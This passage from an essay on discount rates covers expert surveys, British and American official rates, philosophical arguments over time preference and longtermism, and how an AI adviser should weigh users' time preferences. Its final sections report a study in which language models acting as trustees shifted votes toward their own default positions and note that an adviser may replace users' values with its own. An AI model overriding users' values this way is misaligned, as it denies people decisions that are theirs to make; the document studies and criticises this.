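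In practice, the two approaches may produce closer rates than one would expect from the argument between them. Freeman and Groom get 1.875% from an extended Ramsey rule, and real yields on British government bonds were between 1.7% and 2.2% when they wrote. The methods differed more on how much to add for risk. For an average public project, a welfare model supported a premium of about 0.5 percentage points and market evidence supported 1.9, and Freeman and Groom settled on 1. Much of the gap between Stern's 1.4% and Nordhaus's 5.5% may similarly come from the difference between safe and risky returns.

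### Expert surveys

In 2014, Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje asked economists who had published on discounting what real discount rate they would recommend for horizons of more than 100 years. They published the economists' answers in 2018, after putting the same questions to philosophers in 2016 and 2017. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023) compares the two groups.

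| | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 197 | 29 |
| Median recommended rate | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Mean recommended rate | 2.27% | 2.27% |
| Comfortable with 2% | 77% | all but one |
| Median ρ used in the climate model | 0.5% | 0.075% |
| Median η used in the climate model | 1 | 1.25 |
| Average weight on ethical considerations over market evidence | 61.5% | 78.5% |

The philosophers gave less weight to pure time preference, which lowers the rate, but their median η was higher, which raises it. At growth of 1.7% a year, the two pairs of medians give the same answer:

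0.5 + 1 × 1.7 = 2.2 and 0.075 + 1.25 × 1.7 = 2.2.

When Nesje and colleagues entered each pair of medians into an updated version of DICE, the estimated cost of emitting a ton of carbon dioxide in 2020 was $227 with the economists' medians and $219 with the philosophers'. This agreement depends on consumption growth. If consumption stopped growing, the economists' medians would give a discount rate of 0.5% and the philosophers' less than 0.1%.

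The most common answer for ρ in both groups was zero, chosen by 64% of the philosophers and 25% of the economists. Respondents who preferred a positive value most often cited the risk of extinction. Only about a fifth of each group recommended the rate that the Ramsey rule, ρ + ηg, gives for their own inputs, and the economists' recommendations were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than that rate. Economists often wanted to adjust the formula for uncertainty or for the growing scarcity of natural goods. Philosophers more often questioned whether a sum of discounted welfare could account for the rights of future people.

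The consensus among philosophers is less certain than the averages suggest. Only 11 of the 29 philosophers recommended a rate, and nearly half gave no numbers. A sample that small could easily miss a real difference from the economists, and the philosophers who distrusted the framework were probably the least likely to give a number. The surveys are better evidence against high rates, since fewer than 20% of economists and only one philosopher were comfortable with rates above 5%.

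### Official rates in Britain and the United States

On 28 October 2026, Britain's finance ministry, HM Treasury, updated *The Green Book* (2013), its guide to judging public spending, with a new approach to discounting. The University of York (2026) reports that the government cut the headline rate from 3.5% to 3% and accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in Freeman and Groom's review in full and another five in part.

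| Component | Old rate | Freeman and Groom's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, ρ | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| η | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth, g | 2% | 1.5% |
| Rare economic disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Rate before risk premium | 2.5% | 1.875%, rounded up to 2% |
| Catastrophic risk or risk premium | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

The recommended cut comes mainly from an allowance for rare disasters. A small chance of a severe slump makes it more valuable to provide for the future, because people would badly need the money if the slump came. Greater concern for future people explains almost none of the cut. Freeman and Groom left ρ unchanged, and their lower growth forecast and higher η nearly cancel out. For projects that pay off mainly in a severe slump, such as preparing for pandemics, they recommend a rate of only 1.5%.

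Britain has used declining rates since 2003. Under the old schedule, HM Treasury applied 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. Freeman and Groom proposed lowering the rates for these periods to 3%, 2.5% and 2.25%. They advise against any standard rate beyond year 125, because small errors in it compound into very large ones.

Health had its own rate of 1.5%, on the grounds that a year of healthy life doesn't lose value as people grow richer. Freeman and Groom would instead convert health into money, let its value rise by perhaps 2% a year, and discount it at the same rate as everything else. At a headline rate of 3%, that is equivalent to discounting health at about 1%. The distinction would matter if the landfill's harm were illness, because $20 million of illness at today's values would have a present value of about $12 million at that 1% rate.

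The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to analyse regulations in Circular A-4. In 2023, OMB replaced the circular's rates of 3% for effects on consumption and 7% for effects on investment with a single rate of 2%. OMB's *Circular A-94 Appendix D* (2023) shows how it reached that figure from market data. OMB took the average real yield on ten-year Treasury bonds, 1.7%, and added 0.3 percentage points to match a different measure of inflation. The United States has since gone back to the older, higher rates.

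OMB withdrew the 2023 Circular A-4 in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version (*Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*). That brought back the 3% and 7% rates, whereas many experts support 2%, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. OMB (2026) also published discount rates for 2026, but those are for decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building. The accompanying memo rules out using them for regulations or for weighing the costs and benefits of public investment.

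Under the schedule proposed for Britain, the landfill's harm is worth about $5.0 million today, so the council should refuse. It should also refuse at the American rate of 3%, which puts the harm at about $4.6 million, more than twice the saving. At the other American rate, 7%, the harm is worth only about $680,000, a third of the saving, so the council should accept.

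## Whether future welfare should count for less

Britain's new discount rate still includes 0.5% a year for pure time preference. If the council discounted deaths at that 0.5%, one death today would be as bad as about 12 deaths 500 years from now. Higher values have far larger effects over such a long period because the reductions compound.

| ρ per year | Deaths in 50 years that match one today | In 100 years | In 500 years |
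|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 12 |
| 1% | 1.6 | 2.7 | 145 |
| 5% | 11 | 132 | 39 billion |

The last figure is almost five times the present population of the world. Many philosophers, and some economists, conclude that ρ should be zero.

### The case for equal weight

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that, from a universal point of view, "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness" (quoted in Lauwers, 2014, *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*). Frank Ramsey strongly endorsed this view in 1928 (Lauwers, 2014) and considered discounting future enjoyments ethically indefensible (Hammond and Stern, 2018). He still used a discount rate in part of his work because, without one, many plans can have infinite total welfare, which leaves no way to choose between them.

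Sidgwick and Ramsey were utilitarians, but rejecting pure time preference doesn't depend on utilitarianism. John Rawls, one of utilitarianism's best-known critics, also rejected it. Simon Caney, another critic, argues that when a person lives doesn't affect how deserving they are or how pressing their needs are.

Derek Parfit distinguished time itself from the things that tend to come with it. His *Energy Policy and the Further Future* asks how much weight to give remote effects such as deaths from escaped radiation. Forecasts get less reliable further into the future, and later people may be richer. Parfit thought a planner should allow for each of these directly, by as much as it matters in the case at hand. Neither is a reason to care less about a death that will certainly happen. In a 1992 essay, Tyler Cowen and Parfit asked readers to imagine dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra had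 once wanted an extra helping of dessert. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death in Cleopatra's time would have counted for more than 700 million deaths now.

John Broome's *Counting the Cost of Global Warming* (1992) brought the argument into climate economics. Broome accepts that a planner can discount goods, but he would not discount well-being itself.

Cowen also argued that a positive ρ can favour an outcome that is worse for someone and better for nobody. Suppose a clinic can implant a frozen embryo now or in 100 years. The child, Sarah, will have a life worth 100 units of welfare if she is born now and 110 if she is born later, and the choice affects nobody else. At a ρ of 1%, the later life counts as only 41 units, so the planner must prefer the earlier life, even though it is worse for Sarah.

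Discounting also raises a problem about the past. If a ρ of 1% applied to past as well as future events, one death in 1526 would have been as bad as 145 today, which hardly anyone believes. If it applies only to the future, the ranking of two events changes once they are over. Suppose a council with this ρ can prevent either 100 deaths in 2126 or 150 deaths in 2176. It chooses the 100, because the 150 later deaths count as only 91 when discounted to 2126. Its successors in 2200, who no longer discount either group, will think the other choice would have saved 50 more lives, and the council can foresee that they will regret its decision. This is a milder fault than the hyperbolic chooser's, though, because the council never wants to change its plan while it can still act on it.

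### The sacrifice that equal weight may demand

Kenneth Arrow thought that people alive now would have to sacrifice too much if future welfare counted equally. If an investment yields benefits forever, their undiscounted total eventually exceeds any finite sacrifice, so the best plan may require the first generation to give up almost everything. He calculated that, on plausible assumptions, a ρ of zero would require people to save about two-thirds of their income.

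A simple model shows where such a figure comes from. Suppose all income comes from capital that earns a return r, and people save a share s of that income. Capital and consumption then both grow at a rate g = sr. On the best path, the Ramsey rule requires r = ρ + ηg, so

s = (r − ρ)/(ηr).

With ρ = 0, the formula for the savings rate reduces to 1/η. People should save 67% of their income if η = 1.5 and 80% if η = 1.25, the value that Freeman and Groom recommend for Britain. If η = 1, under the formula they should save everything forever, so there is no best plan.

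A small ρ barely reduces the sacrifice. With a 5% return and η = 1.5, a ρ of 0.5% lowers the saving share only from 67% to 60%. Lowering it to 20% requires a ρ of 3.5%, and at that rate one death today counts as much as about 30 million deaths 500 years from now. Other assumptions matter at least as much. An η of 3 halves the saving share without any time preference, and so does technical progress that makes later people richer without saving. Some economists therefore respond to Arrow by raising η.

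Cowen and Parfit argue that someone can believe a stranger's welfare matters as much as their own without believing that they must give up most of their income for strangers. Most people already think this about the distant poor, and nobody justifies it by discounting welfare for each mile of distance. The philosopher Christian Tarsney points out that an American donor should prefer preventing two cases of malaria in Ethiopia to preventing one in Belize, even though Ethiopia is much farther away.

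A limit on sacrifice also serves a different purpose from a discount rate. Suppose a town has a fixed safety budget that can prevent either 10 deaths in 100 years or 20 deaths in 200 years. A council with a ρ of 1% would choose to prevent the 10 deaths. It can't be doing so to spare the present, because both options cost the present the same amount.

Arrow's complaint has more force than the comparison with foreign aid suggests. Aid usually goes from richer people to poorer ones, whereas saving for posterity probably takes from poorer people to benefit richer ones. But that is a reason to care about inequality between generations, which η already measures.

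Joseph Heath defended a positive ρ in 2016 partly by arguing that, without it, people might never get to enjoy anything. If investment always produces more welfare later, a plan to start consuming in year 100 is worse than a plan to start in year 101, which is worse than a plan to start in year 102. Any plan to start consuming in a given year is therefore worse than a plan to start later.

Tarsney replies with a story about a man sent to hell by mistake. Satan gives him a pass for one day in heaven, after which he will go to limbo forever. The value of the pass doubles with each day he stays in hell, so waiting one more day always looks worthwhile and he never leaves. If each day had 51% less weight than the one before, he would leave at once, because a doubled pass tomorrow would be worth only 0.98 of a single pass today. But Satan could then triple the pass's value each day instead. He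 could also offer one day in heaven followed by an eternity in hell, and the man would accept, because all the later days together would count for only 0.96 of the first. The problem arises because payoffs can grow without limit, and no fixed discount rate reliably protects against it.

Heath also argues from institutions that towns and states look after their own residents even though distance has no moral importance, so perhaps each generation should mainly look after itself and the next one or two. This division of labour makes sense for aid but is much less convincing for harm, which is what the landfill involves. A town that leaves flood relief elsewhere to other towns still has no right to divert its floodwater onto them. Heath's practical reasons, that distant people are harder to help and effects on them are harder to predict, belong in the engineers' estimate, not in ρ.

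### Ties to one's own descendants

Caney's argument assumes that caring less about someone means giving them a lower moral status. In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, Andreas Mogensen denies this. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but doesn't think that other people have a lower status or that everybody should put her first. His reason for favouring her is agent-relative, meaning that it depends on his relationship to her. The next generation consists of the present generation's children, nephews and nieces, and its ties weaken with each generation after that. People may therefore be entitled to give each generation somewhat less weight than the one before. One philosopher surveyed by Nesje and colleagues similarly thought it acceptable, and in many contexts required, to favour those "nearer and dearer".

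If concern halves with every 30-year generation, ρ is about 2.3% a year. Parfit objected to deriving a standard discount rate this way because he thought that special relationships make no difference when someone inflicts grave harm, and that the rate would have to fall over time.

Mogensen answers the first objection with the trolley problem, in which a bystander can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley towards one. The bystander has a much stronger reason not to divert it if that one person is their own child, so relationships do affect the ethics of harm. He adds that a large policy changes who is born. After a few centuries, perhaps nobody alive would have existed under the alternative, and on some accounts a policy can't harm people who would not have existed without it.

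The trolley case shows that a parent may refuse to sacrifice their child for strangers, but not that the parent may poison a stranger's well to buy the child a bicycle. The landfill looks more like poisoning the well, because it would save present residents money by making later ones ill.

Parfit's second objection seems right if strangers have any claim at all. Suppose a stranger counts for a tenth as much as one's own child, and the extra concern for kin halves every 30 years. The weight on a person born t years after the child is then

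0.1 + 0.9 × 2^(−t/30).

One death among today's children counts as much as about eight deaths 150 years from now, or ten deaths either 500 or 5,000 years from now. At a constant discount rate of 2.3% a year, it would count as much as more than 100,000 deaths 500 years from now. Kinship can therefore justify some discounting over the first few generations, but the rate should then fall almost to zero.

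Kinship also connects each person to only some future people. A stranger's baby born next year is no closer kin than a stranger's baby born in 2500. Mogensen suggests that this matters less when humanity decides something together, such as how far to limit climate change, because everyone who lives later will descend from someone in the group. This reply applies better to a climate treaty than to a landfill, since many of the people who drink the town's water in year 50 may descend from families that now live elsewhere.

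### What citizens prefer

An elected government might discount future welfare because its citizens do. Some economists try to infer ρ and η from the behaviour of democratic governments. *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change* (Kelleher 2024) describes one attempt, which assumes that governments invest until the market interest rate equals ρ + ηg and then solves for the two parameters. Kelleher replies that this method reveals, at best, what nations value now, and that they can still ask whether they should value it.

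Citizens may not want the government to copy their impatience. David Hume called his own preference for a smaller, nearer good a "natural infirmity" and said he would gladly be free of it. Broome objects that basing the decision on present people's preferences disenfranchises everyone not yet born. Tarsney argues that the appeal to democracy doesn't settle the question, because even if a representative must do whatever voters want, the voters still have to decide how much weight later people deserve.

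Kelleher defends one use of market rates that doesn't depend on citizens' impatience. Economists who study markets often look for an efficient outcome, in which nobody can get more of what they want without someone else getting less. Suppose a person 100 years from now would pay up to $1,000 to avoid some pollution. At 3% interest, $52 invested today will grow to $1,000 by then, so a trustee acting for that person could offer a polluter at most $52 today. Discounting at the interest rate converts the payment into today's money without implying that the later person's welfare matters a nineteenth as much.

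Efficiency leaves much undecided, however. The correct interest rates are those of an economy that has already dealt with its pollution, and they may differ from today's market rates. There are also many efficient outcomes, depending on who starts with which rights. If the residents of year 50 own the right to clean water, the council has to buy their permission to pollute it. If the present residents instead own the right to pollute, the later residents have to pay them to line the site. Both outcomes are efficient under the theory, which gives no reason to prefer one.

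### Ranking endless futures

The most technical case for impatience starts from the problem that troubled Ramsey. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few simple postulates about plans with no final date imply impatience, at least for broad classes of plans. Lauwers sets out a later version, in which Tjalling Koopmans ranked all streams of consumption that stay within some finite limits. Besides being complete and transitive, the ranking has to satisfy five conditions:

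- Continuity: a small enough change in a stream never reverses a strict preference, where the size of a change is the largest difference it makes in any one period.
- Sensitivity: a change in the first period alone sometimes matters.
- Independence: how one or two early periods trade off does not depend on what happens later, and the ranking of later periods does not depend on the first.
- Stationarity: if two streams begin with the same amount, removing it and moving everything else forward by one period leaves their ranking unchanged.
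- Monotonicity: a stream that gives every period at least as much as another is at least as good.

Any such ranking orders the streams by a discounted sum,

(1 − α)[u(x₁) + αu(x₂) + α²u(x₃) + …],

where α lies strictly between 0 and 1. Independence is what allows a sum, and stationarity makes each weight the same fraction of the one before. Continuity then keeps α below 1. With equal weights, giving every later generation a gain of any size, however tiny, would outweigh a large loss to the first, so arbitrarily small changes could reverse the ranking. The same feature of equal weighting produces Arrow's excessive sacrifice.

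Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, drops independence and stationarity. In Peter Diamond's theorem, each generation has a utility between 0 and 1. No complete and transitive ranking of all such streams can satisfy these three conditions together:

- Finite anonymity: swapping the utilities of two generations leaves the stream exactly as good.
- Strong Pareto: raising one generation's utility without lowering anyone else's makes the stream better.
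- Continuity, in the same sense as before.

An example shows why anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity conflict. Suppose a stream contains every fraction from 0 to 1 exactly once, each as the utility of one generation. If the generation at 0 moves up to 1, and the generations at 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 each move down one step, the same five utilities are only rearranged, so by anonymity the new stream is as good as the original. With a thousand steps instead of four, one generation still gains a full unit, but nobody loses more than a thousandth. As the steps shrink, the rearranged streams get arbitrarily close to a stream in which one generation gains a full unit and nobody loses anything. By strong Pareto, this stream is strictly better than the original. By continuity, the rearranged streams close enough to it must also be strictly better than the original, but by anonymity they are exactly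 as good.

Diamond's theorem rules out equal treatment, but deriving a constant discount rate also requires stationarity and independence. Continuity is also a substantive assumption, because it depends on which streams count as close to each other. Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026), in *Future-blindness and the product topology*, study another common definition of closeness, under which a stream with a single benefit gets closer to a stream with none as the benefit moves further into the future. They prove that every preference that is continuous in this sense depends on only finitely many periods. Economists find the definition convenient because it guarantees that a best plan exists, but it also imposes extreme impatience.

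Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that a complete ranking can combine equal treatment with strong Pareto if it gives up continuity. But Luc Lauwers and William Zame later proved that nobody can construct such a ranking explicitly, so no planner could use it. A planner can instead leave some pairs of streams unranked, for example by preferring one stream to another only if some finite number of swaps between generations makes it at least as good for every generation and better for at least one. *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (Pivato and Fleurbaey, 2024) surveys many other criteria, including some that compare averages and some that focus on the worst-off.

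None of this supports a ρ of 1%. The economist Partha Dasgupta has pointed out that any positive value, however small, satisfies the theorems, and a rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰% a year would make no noticeable difference over any period that matters in practice. Humanity will also probably end at some point, in which case the real horizon is finite, though unknown. Hammond and Stern derive an objective that treats everyone equally when the size of the population is uncertain.

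Over an endless future, discounting at even a tiny constant rate can rank a plan that ends in ruin above a sustainable one. In an example from Lauwers, people can manage a forest sustainably and have a utility of 0.25 in every period. Or they can live on 0.1 for n periods and then cut the forest down over the next n periods, with a utility of 1 in each, after which they have nothing. At a discount rate of 1% a period, the best n is about 80, and the second plan has a discounted value of 0.30, against 0.25 for the first. At 0.1%, the best n is about 800 and the discounted values are the same as before. Lowering the rate further postpones the destruction of the forest, but as long as it stays above zero, the second plan still has the higher discounted value.

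Koopmans had an ethical preference for treating generations equally but gave it up because of the mathematics. He described denying distant generations permanently higher consumption, when providing it would require a large sacrifice from the present, as "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin." Hammond and Stern say that Arrow also accepted the mathematical argument, perhaps rather reluctantly. The argument gives good reason to doubt that a perfect ranking of endless futures exists, but little reason to count a death in year 50 as less bad than one today, because comparing the two deaths doesn't require an infinite sum.

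### From equal weight to longtermism

Longtermists draw a much larger conclusion from ρ = 0. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are also among the best for the far future. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) applies similar reasoning to human extinction and other catastrophes humanity could never recover from.

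Suppose 125 million people are born each year, roughly the number that keeps a population of ten billion steady if people live for 80 years. If humanity can expect to last another 80,000 years, ten trillion lives are still to come. A project that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion then saves 10,000 lives in expectation, more than a project that is certain to save 1,000 people now. With a ρ of 1%, all the lives after the first century count as only about 4.6 billion, even if humanity lasts for ever. The same reduction in risk is then worth fewer than five lives, far less than saving 1,000 people now.

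This result requires a very large expected future as well as equal weight. If the yearly chance of extinction stayed at 0.1%, humanity could expect to last only about 1,000 years. The project would then save about 125 lives in expectation, so the sure rescue would be better even with ρ = 0. An expectation of 80,000 years could come from a 10% chance that the yearly risk soon falls to one in 800,000. Almost all of the project's expected value would then depend on that optimistic case, much as the lowest possible interest rate dominates Weitzman's average.

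People today must also be able to do something whose effects last. If the benefit of a policy fades by 1% a year, its total is about 100 times its first-year benefit, however long humanity survives. A ρ of 1% would have the same effect on the total. Longtermists focus on extinction because it is permanent, so preventing it changes everything that comes afterwards.

The calculation also counts the creation of new people as a benefit. Someone could give full weight to everyone who will ever live and still think nothing is lost if a person never exists. They would have a strong reason to protect the people who will drink the town's water in the future, but a much weaker reason to ensure that future people exist at all.

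### Unknown effects and tiny probabilities

Someone who accepts all of these premises may still be unable to tell which action is better, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. Some cases are harmless. For example, a traffic jam can change which children local couples conceive, and one of their descendants could become a tyrant or a great doctor. We have no more reason to expect one than the other, so the two possibilities cancel out.

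The harder cases have serious arguments on both sides. Faster economic growth may give later people the means to prevent catastrophes, but it may also bring forward the weapons that cause them. If growth changes the chance of extinction by one in a billion, it saves or loses 10,000 lives in the earlier example, and there is little evidence about which. With ρ = 0, effects like this can outweigh everything people can measure. A positive ρ would make the estimate look steadier, but being unable to predict someone's welfare is no reason to think it matters less. Longtermists usually reply by pointing to projects with more predictable effects, such as looking for asteroids on course to hit the Earth. That is a reasonable defence of asteroid surveys, but it doesn't apply to most of what governments do.

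Tiny probabilities cause a different problem. Suppose a foundation can either save 1,000 people for certain or fund a project with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of making 10²⁴ good lives possible. The project's expected value is a million good lives, so a foundation that maximises expected welfare would fund it, even though the project will almost certainly achieve nothing.

Ignoring any chance below, say, one in a billion would avoid the gamble, but it would also mean ignoring small risks that add up. If ten billion people each take an independent one-in-ten-billion risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them causes it is about 63%. Putting a ceiling on total value also avoids the gamble, but it implies that saving another million people hardly matters once enough others are safe. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that a theory must accept some gambles of this type, refuse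 some enormous gains because of a tiny extra risk, or give up transitivity. Discounting doesn't remove the problem, since the same problem arises with a lottery drawn tomorrow if the prize is large enough.

### One rate for many reasons

Tarsney thinks that several of the arguments for discounting raise legitimate considerations, such as the limits of what people must sacrifice or the likelihood that later people will be richer. But he considers it a mistake to express them all as one yearly rate, because few of them change steadily with time. He argues that the resulting rate is too poor an approximation to be useful in long-term climate decisions.

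He gives the example of two people who will each be half as rich as the donor, one living 50 years from now and the other 100. If η = 1, a dollar does twice as much good for either of them as for the donor. Expressing this as a discount rate requires −1.4% a year for the first person and −0.7% for the second. Both rates give the same weight of two because the recipients are equally poor, but expressing the weight as a rate obscures this.

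Economic growth is a poor guide to how much to discount environmental losses, because a richer society may value clean rivers just as much, or more. Average growth is also weak evidence of how well off the poorest people in the future will be, and they may suffer most from climate change. The calculation behind the Ramsey rule applies to small changes along a fixed path, but a climate policy can change the path itself, including how many people will live.

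Tarsney would therefore list ordinary consumption, environmental losses, disease and displacement, deaths, and the risk of a global catastrophe separately. He would also separate losses to the rich from losses to the poor, and ask openly how much people today should have to give up. For the landfill, the council would see the $2 million saving beside the expected number of illnesses and deaths in year 50. The chance that the town finds another water supply would appear on its own line.

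With the list, the council must still decide how many illnesses are worth $2 million, and officials have more room to favour a project they already like. A finance ministry that compares hundreds of projects has good reason to want a common rule. The ministry can meet part of Tarsney's criticism within such a rule by letting the value of particular goods change over time, as Freeman and Groom do for health. But this works only for goods the ministry has priced separately, and the engineers' $20 million is a single figure.

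## Whose discount rate an AI adviser should apply

A finance ministry can publish one discount rate because all its projects draw on the same public money. A chatbot's users have less in common. Consider three requests:

- A 35-year-old asks whether to put $1,000 into a pension that earns 4% a year after inflation. The money would grow to about $3,240 by age 65.
- A doctor asks whether a patient should take a drug whose side effects amount to 30 days of illness this year. The drug would prevent 60 days of equally bad illness in 20 years.
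- An official asks whether to build a flood barrier that costs $100 million now and prevents $4 million of damage a year for the next century.

Suppose the 35-year-old owes money on a credit card at 20% interest. Paying off the card saves more than the pension would earn, so 20% is the right rate for judging the contribution. If the doctor used 20%, the 30 days of side effects would outweigh three years of illness 20 years from now. If the official used it, a century of flood protection would be worth $20 million, a fifth of its cost. A rate of 1.4% would easily justify the barrier, but it would also make the pension contribution look worth twice the amount paid in, while the card debt kept growing.

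The rates differ because the three decisions delay different things. Money can earn interest or pay off a debt, so the saver's rate depends on what else the saver could do with the $1,000. A month of good health can't be invested, but the doctor has a reason to discount the later illness if the patient may die of something else first. For a patient with a 50% chance of living another 20 years, the drug prevents 30 days of illness on average, which only just offsets the side effects. For a patient with a 95% chance, it prevents 57 days. The saver's debts and the patient's life expectancy are irrelevant to the barrier, which mostly protects people who are not yet born.

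### Whose patience counts in personal advice

An adviser who knows a saver's debts and chances of survival still doesn't know how patient the saver is, or should be. Suppose the saver has no debts and discounts quasi-hyperbolically, with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.97 a year, and that an extra dollar is equally useful at 35 and at 65. The adviser could then value the pension money in three ways.

| Rate the adviser applies | Value today of $3,240 at age 65 | Advice on the $1,000 |
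|---|---|---|
| The saver's revealed rate (β and δ) | $910 | Spend it |
| The saver's considered rate (δ only) | $1,300 | Save it |
| The adviser's view that every year of a life counts equally | $3,240 | Save it |

The case for using the saver's revealed discount rate is that it's their life. They also know things the adviser doesn't, such as whether the rent is overdue, so what looks like impatience may be sensible. But people's choices imply very different rates from one purchase to the next, so there may be no single revealed rate to apply. An adviser that learns from past spending would also keep recommending whatever the saver already does too much of. Keeping the detailed spending record it needs would reduce the saver's privacy.

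A model may also respond differently when it simulates a user than when it advises one. Ross and colleagues had GPT-4 role-play people of different ages and, separately, advise them. Its attitude to losses changed with the person's age, but differently in the two roles. They didn't run this comparison on questions about time, so the result is only a hint that a simulated saver's patience could differ from the patience the model advises.

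The considered rate removes present bias and keeps the rest of the person's preferences. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin proposed judging a present-biased person's choices from a long-run perspective, as the person would have seen them beforehand. A year earlier, spending the $1,000 and saving it were both in the future, so the choice depended only on δ, and the person would have preferred the pension.

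The saver who won't contribute $1,000 today would agree now to contribute it next year, because the saver currently values next year's $1,000 at $679 and the pension money it would produce at $883. An adviser can suggest signing up now for payments that start in a year, without overriding the saver's current preferences.

The long-run criterion assumes that the earlier self is the better judge, which isn't always true. A patient who planned to take the drug but stops after a week may be responding to new information, such as nausea that is worse than expected, rather than showing present bias. The adviser also has to distinguish present bias from steep discounting and from reasonable doubt that the pension fund will pay out.

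One clear attraction of using the adviser's own view of the user's good is that advisers often know more, as a doctor does who has seen what the illness does to people. But much of this extra knowledge is factual, and an adviser can pass on facts without imposing a discount rate. Suppose a saver with no present bias works out the return using simple interest and expects $2,200 at 65. At δ = 0.97 that is worth about $880 today, so they spend the $1,000. If the adviser corrects the sum to $3,240, they save the money instead, even though they care about old age no more than before.

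If the saver understands all this and still prefers to spend the money, an adviser who keeps pressing is being paternalistic. Someone may have good reasons to want more from their thirties than from their seventies. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* says that AI systems should neither nudge users towards short-sighted choices nor contain hidden value judgements.

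The considered rate seems the best default for personal advice, provided the user supplies the evidence of present bias. A user who writes that they keep meaning to start a pension has described a plan they failed to carry out, and an adviser can reasonably encourage them to follow it. A user who says only that they would rather have the money now has not described any such plan. For the doctor's question, the relevant preferences are the patient's, even though the doctor is asking.

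### Delegates and trustees

In political theory, a delegate votes as the people they represent would vote, while a trustee votes according to their own judgment of those people's interests. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two roles in GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku (the paper gives no version numbers for the Claude models). GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. The models then voted on behalf of each person on ten contested policies, such as raising immigration, and on five topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccinating schoolchildren. Each policy also appeared in an opposite wording.

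As a delegate, the model simply predicted the person's vote. As a trustee, it scored how good each outcome would be for the person, from 0 to 100, and Fulay and colleagues combined the scores in two ways. One was exponential discounting over six five-year periods:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅.

An α of 0.9 here means a discount rate of about 2.1% a year. An α of 1 gives the next 30 years equal weight and everything after them none. The other method used only two scores:

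U = αu_short + (1 − α)u_long.

In this formula, a lower α favours the long term, which is the reverse of the exponential version. At α = 0 the trustee gives the short term no weight, which is more extreme than having no time preference.

The weighting can decide a vote, as in the case of Maria, a fictional Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. A Claude model scored her outcomes with universal healthcare at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and her outcomes without it at 75 and 50. If α is the weight on the short term, the totals are 70 − 15α for yes and 50 + 25α for no, so the trustee votes yes whenever α is below one half. The delegate predicted that Maria would vote no.

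Fulay and colleagues also recorded each model's default vote, the one it cast when the prompt described no voter. On the contested policies, weighting the long term heavily moved every model's votes towards its default.

| Model | Delegate votes matching the model's default | Long-term trustee votes matching it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
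| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

These defaults leaned liberal, so the shift was largest for Republican profiles, whose match with the default rose from 19% to 62%. For Democratic profiles, the match fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. Profiles with incomes under $50,000 also shifted much more than those with incomes over $100,000.

The same weighting mostly moved votes towards the expert consensus on topics that had one. Average support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Agreement with experts rose by 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and 4 for Claude Haiku, but fell for GPT-4o mini. That model's trustee votes depended heavily on wording. It voted to allow genetically modified food for every profile, but also voted to ban it in 97% of cases.

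A simple drift towards the models' defaults would make them look wiser on settled questions and more biased on open ones, since the defaults already agreed with the experts on the settled topics, as Fulay and colleagues acknowledge. The results therefore don't show that taking the long view makes a model wiser or more biased. A better test would use topics on which a model's default is known to be wrong.

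Some of the disagreement between delegate and trustee is unrelated to time. For Margaret, a fictional Republican in poor health, GPT-4o scored a universal state pension at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, against 50 and 40 without it. The trustee therefore votes yes at every value of α, but the delegate predicted a no vote because Margaret believes in self-reliance. Changing the discount rate can't reconcile them because they disagree about what is good for her. The example can't show whether a real person in her position would be grateful for the trustee's vote, and an adviser that claims to serve a user's long-term interests may be replacing the user's values with its own.

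### What the developers' documents say

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution*, a published description of the character it wants them to have. The January 2026 version (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to give weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user" as well as immediate interests, "without being paternalistic or dishonest". It accepts reliance on Claude of a kind that "a person would endorse on reflection", a standard close to the considered rate. But if someone decides on a risky personal venture, Claude may voice concern and should then respect the decision. For the saver, this suggests explaining what the pension would pay and then helping with whichever option they choose.

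The constitution sets no discount rate and doesn't discuss future generations. It comes closest in a passage on avoiding catastrophes that would make "the world's long-term prospects much worse". That passage expresses concern for the distant future, but an official couldn't use it to decide whether preventing $4 million of flood damage in 2100 justifies spending money now.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the values behind the revision. One is human agency, which asks a model to help people make and carry out their own decisions. Another is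 care for the situation of anyone its behaviour affects. A third, minimising harm, asks the model to consider what its actions could foreseeably lead to.

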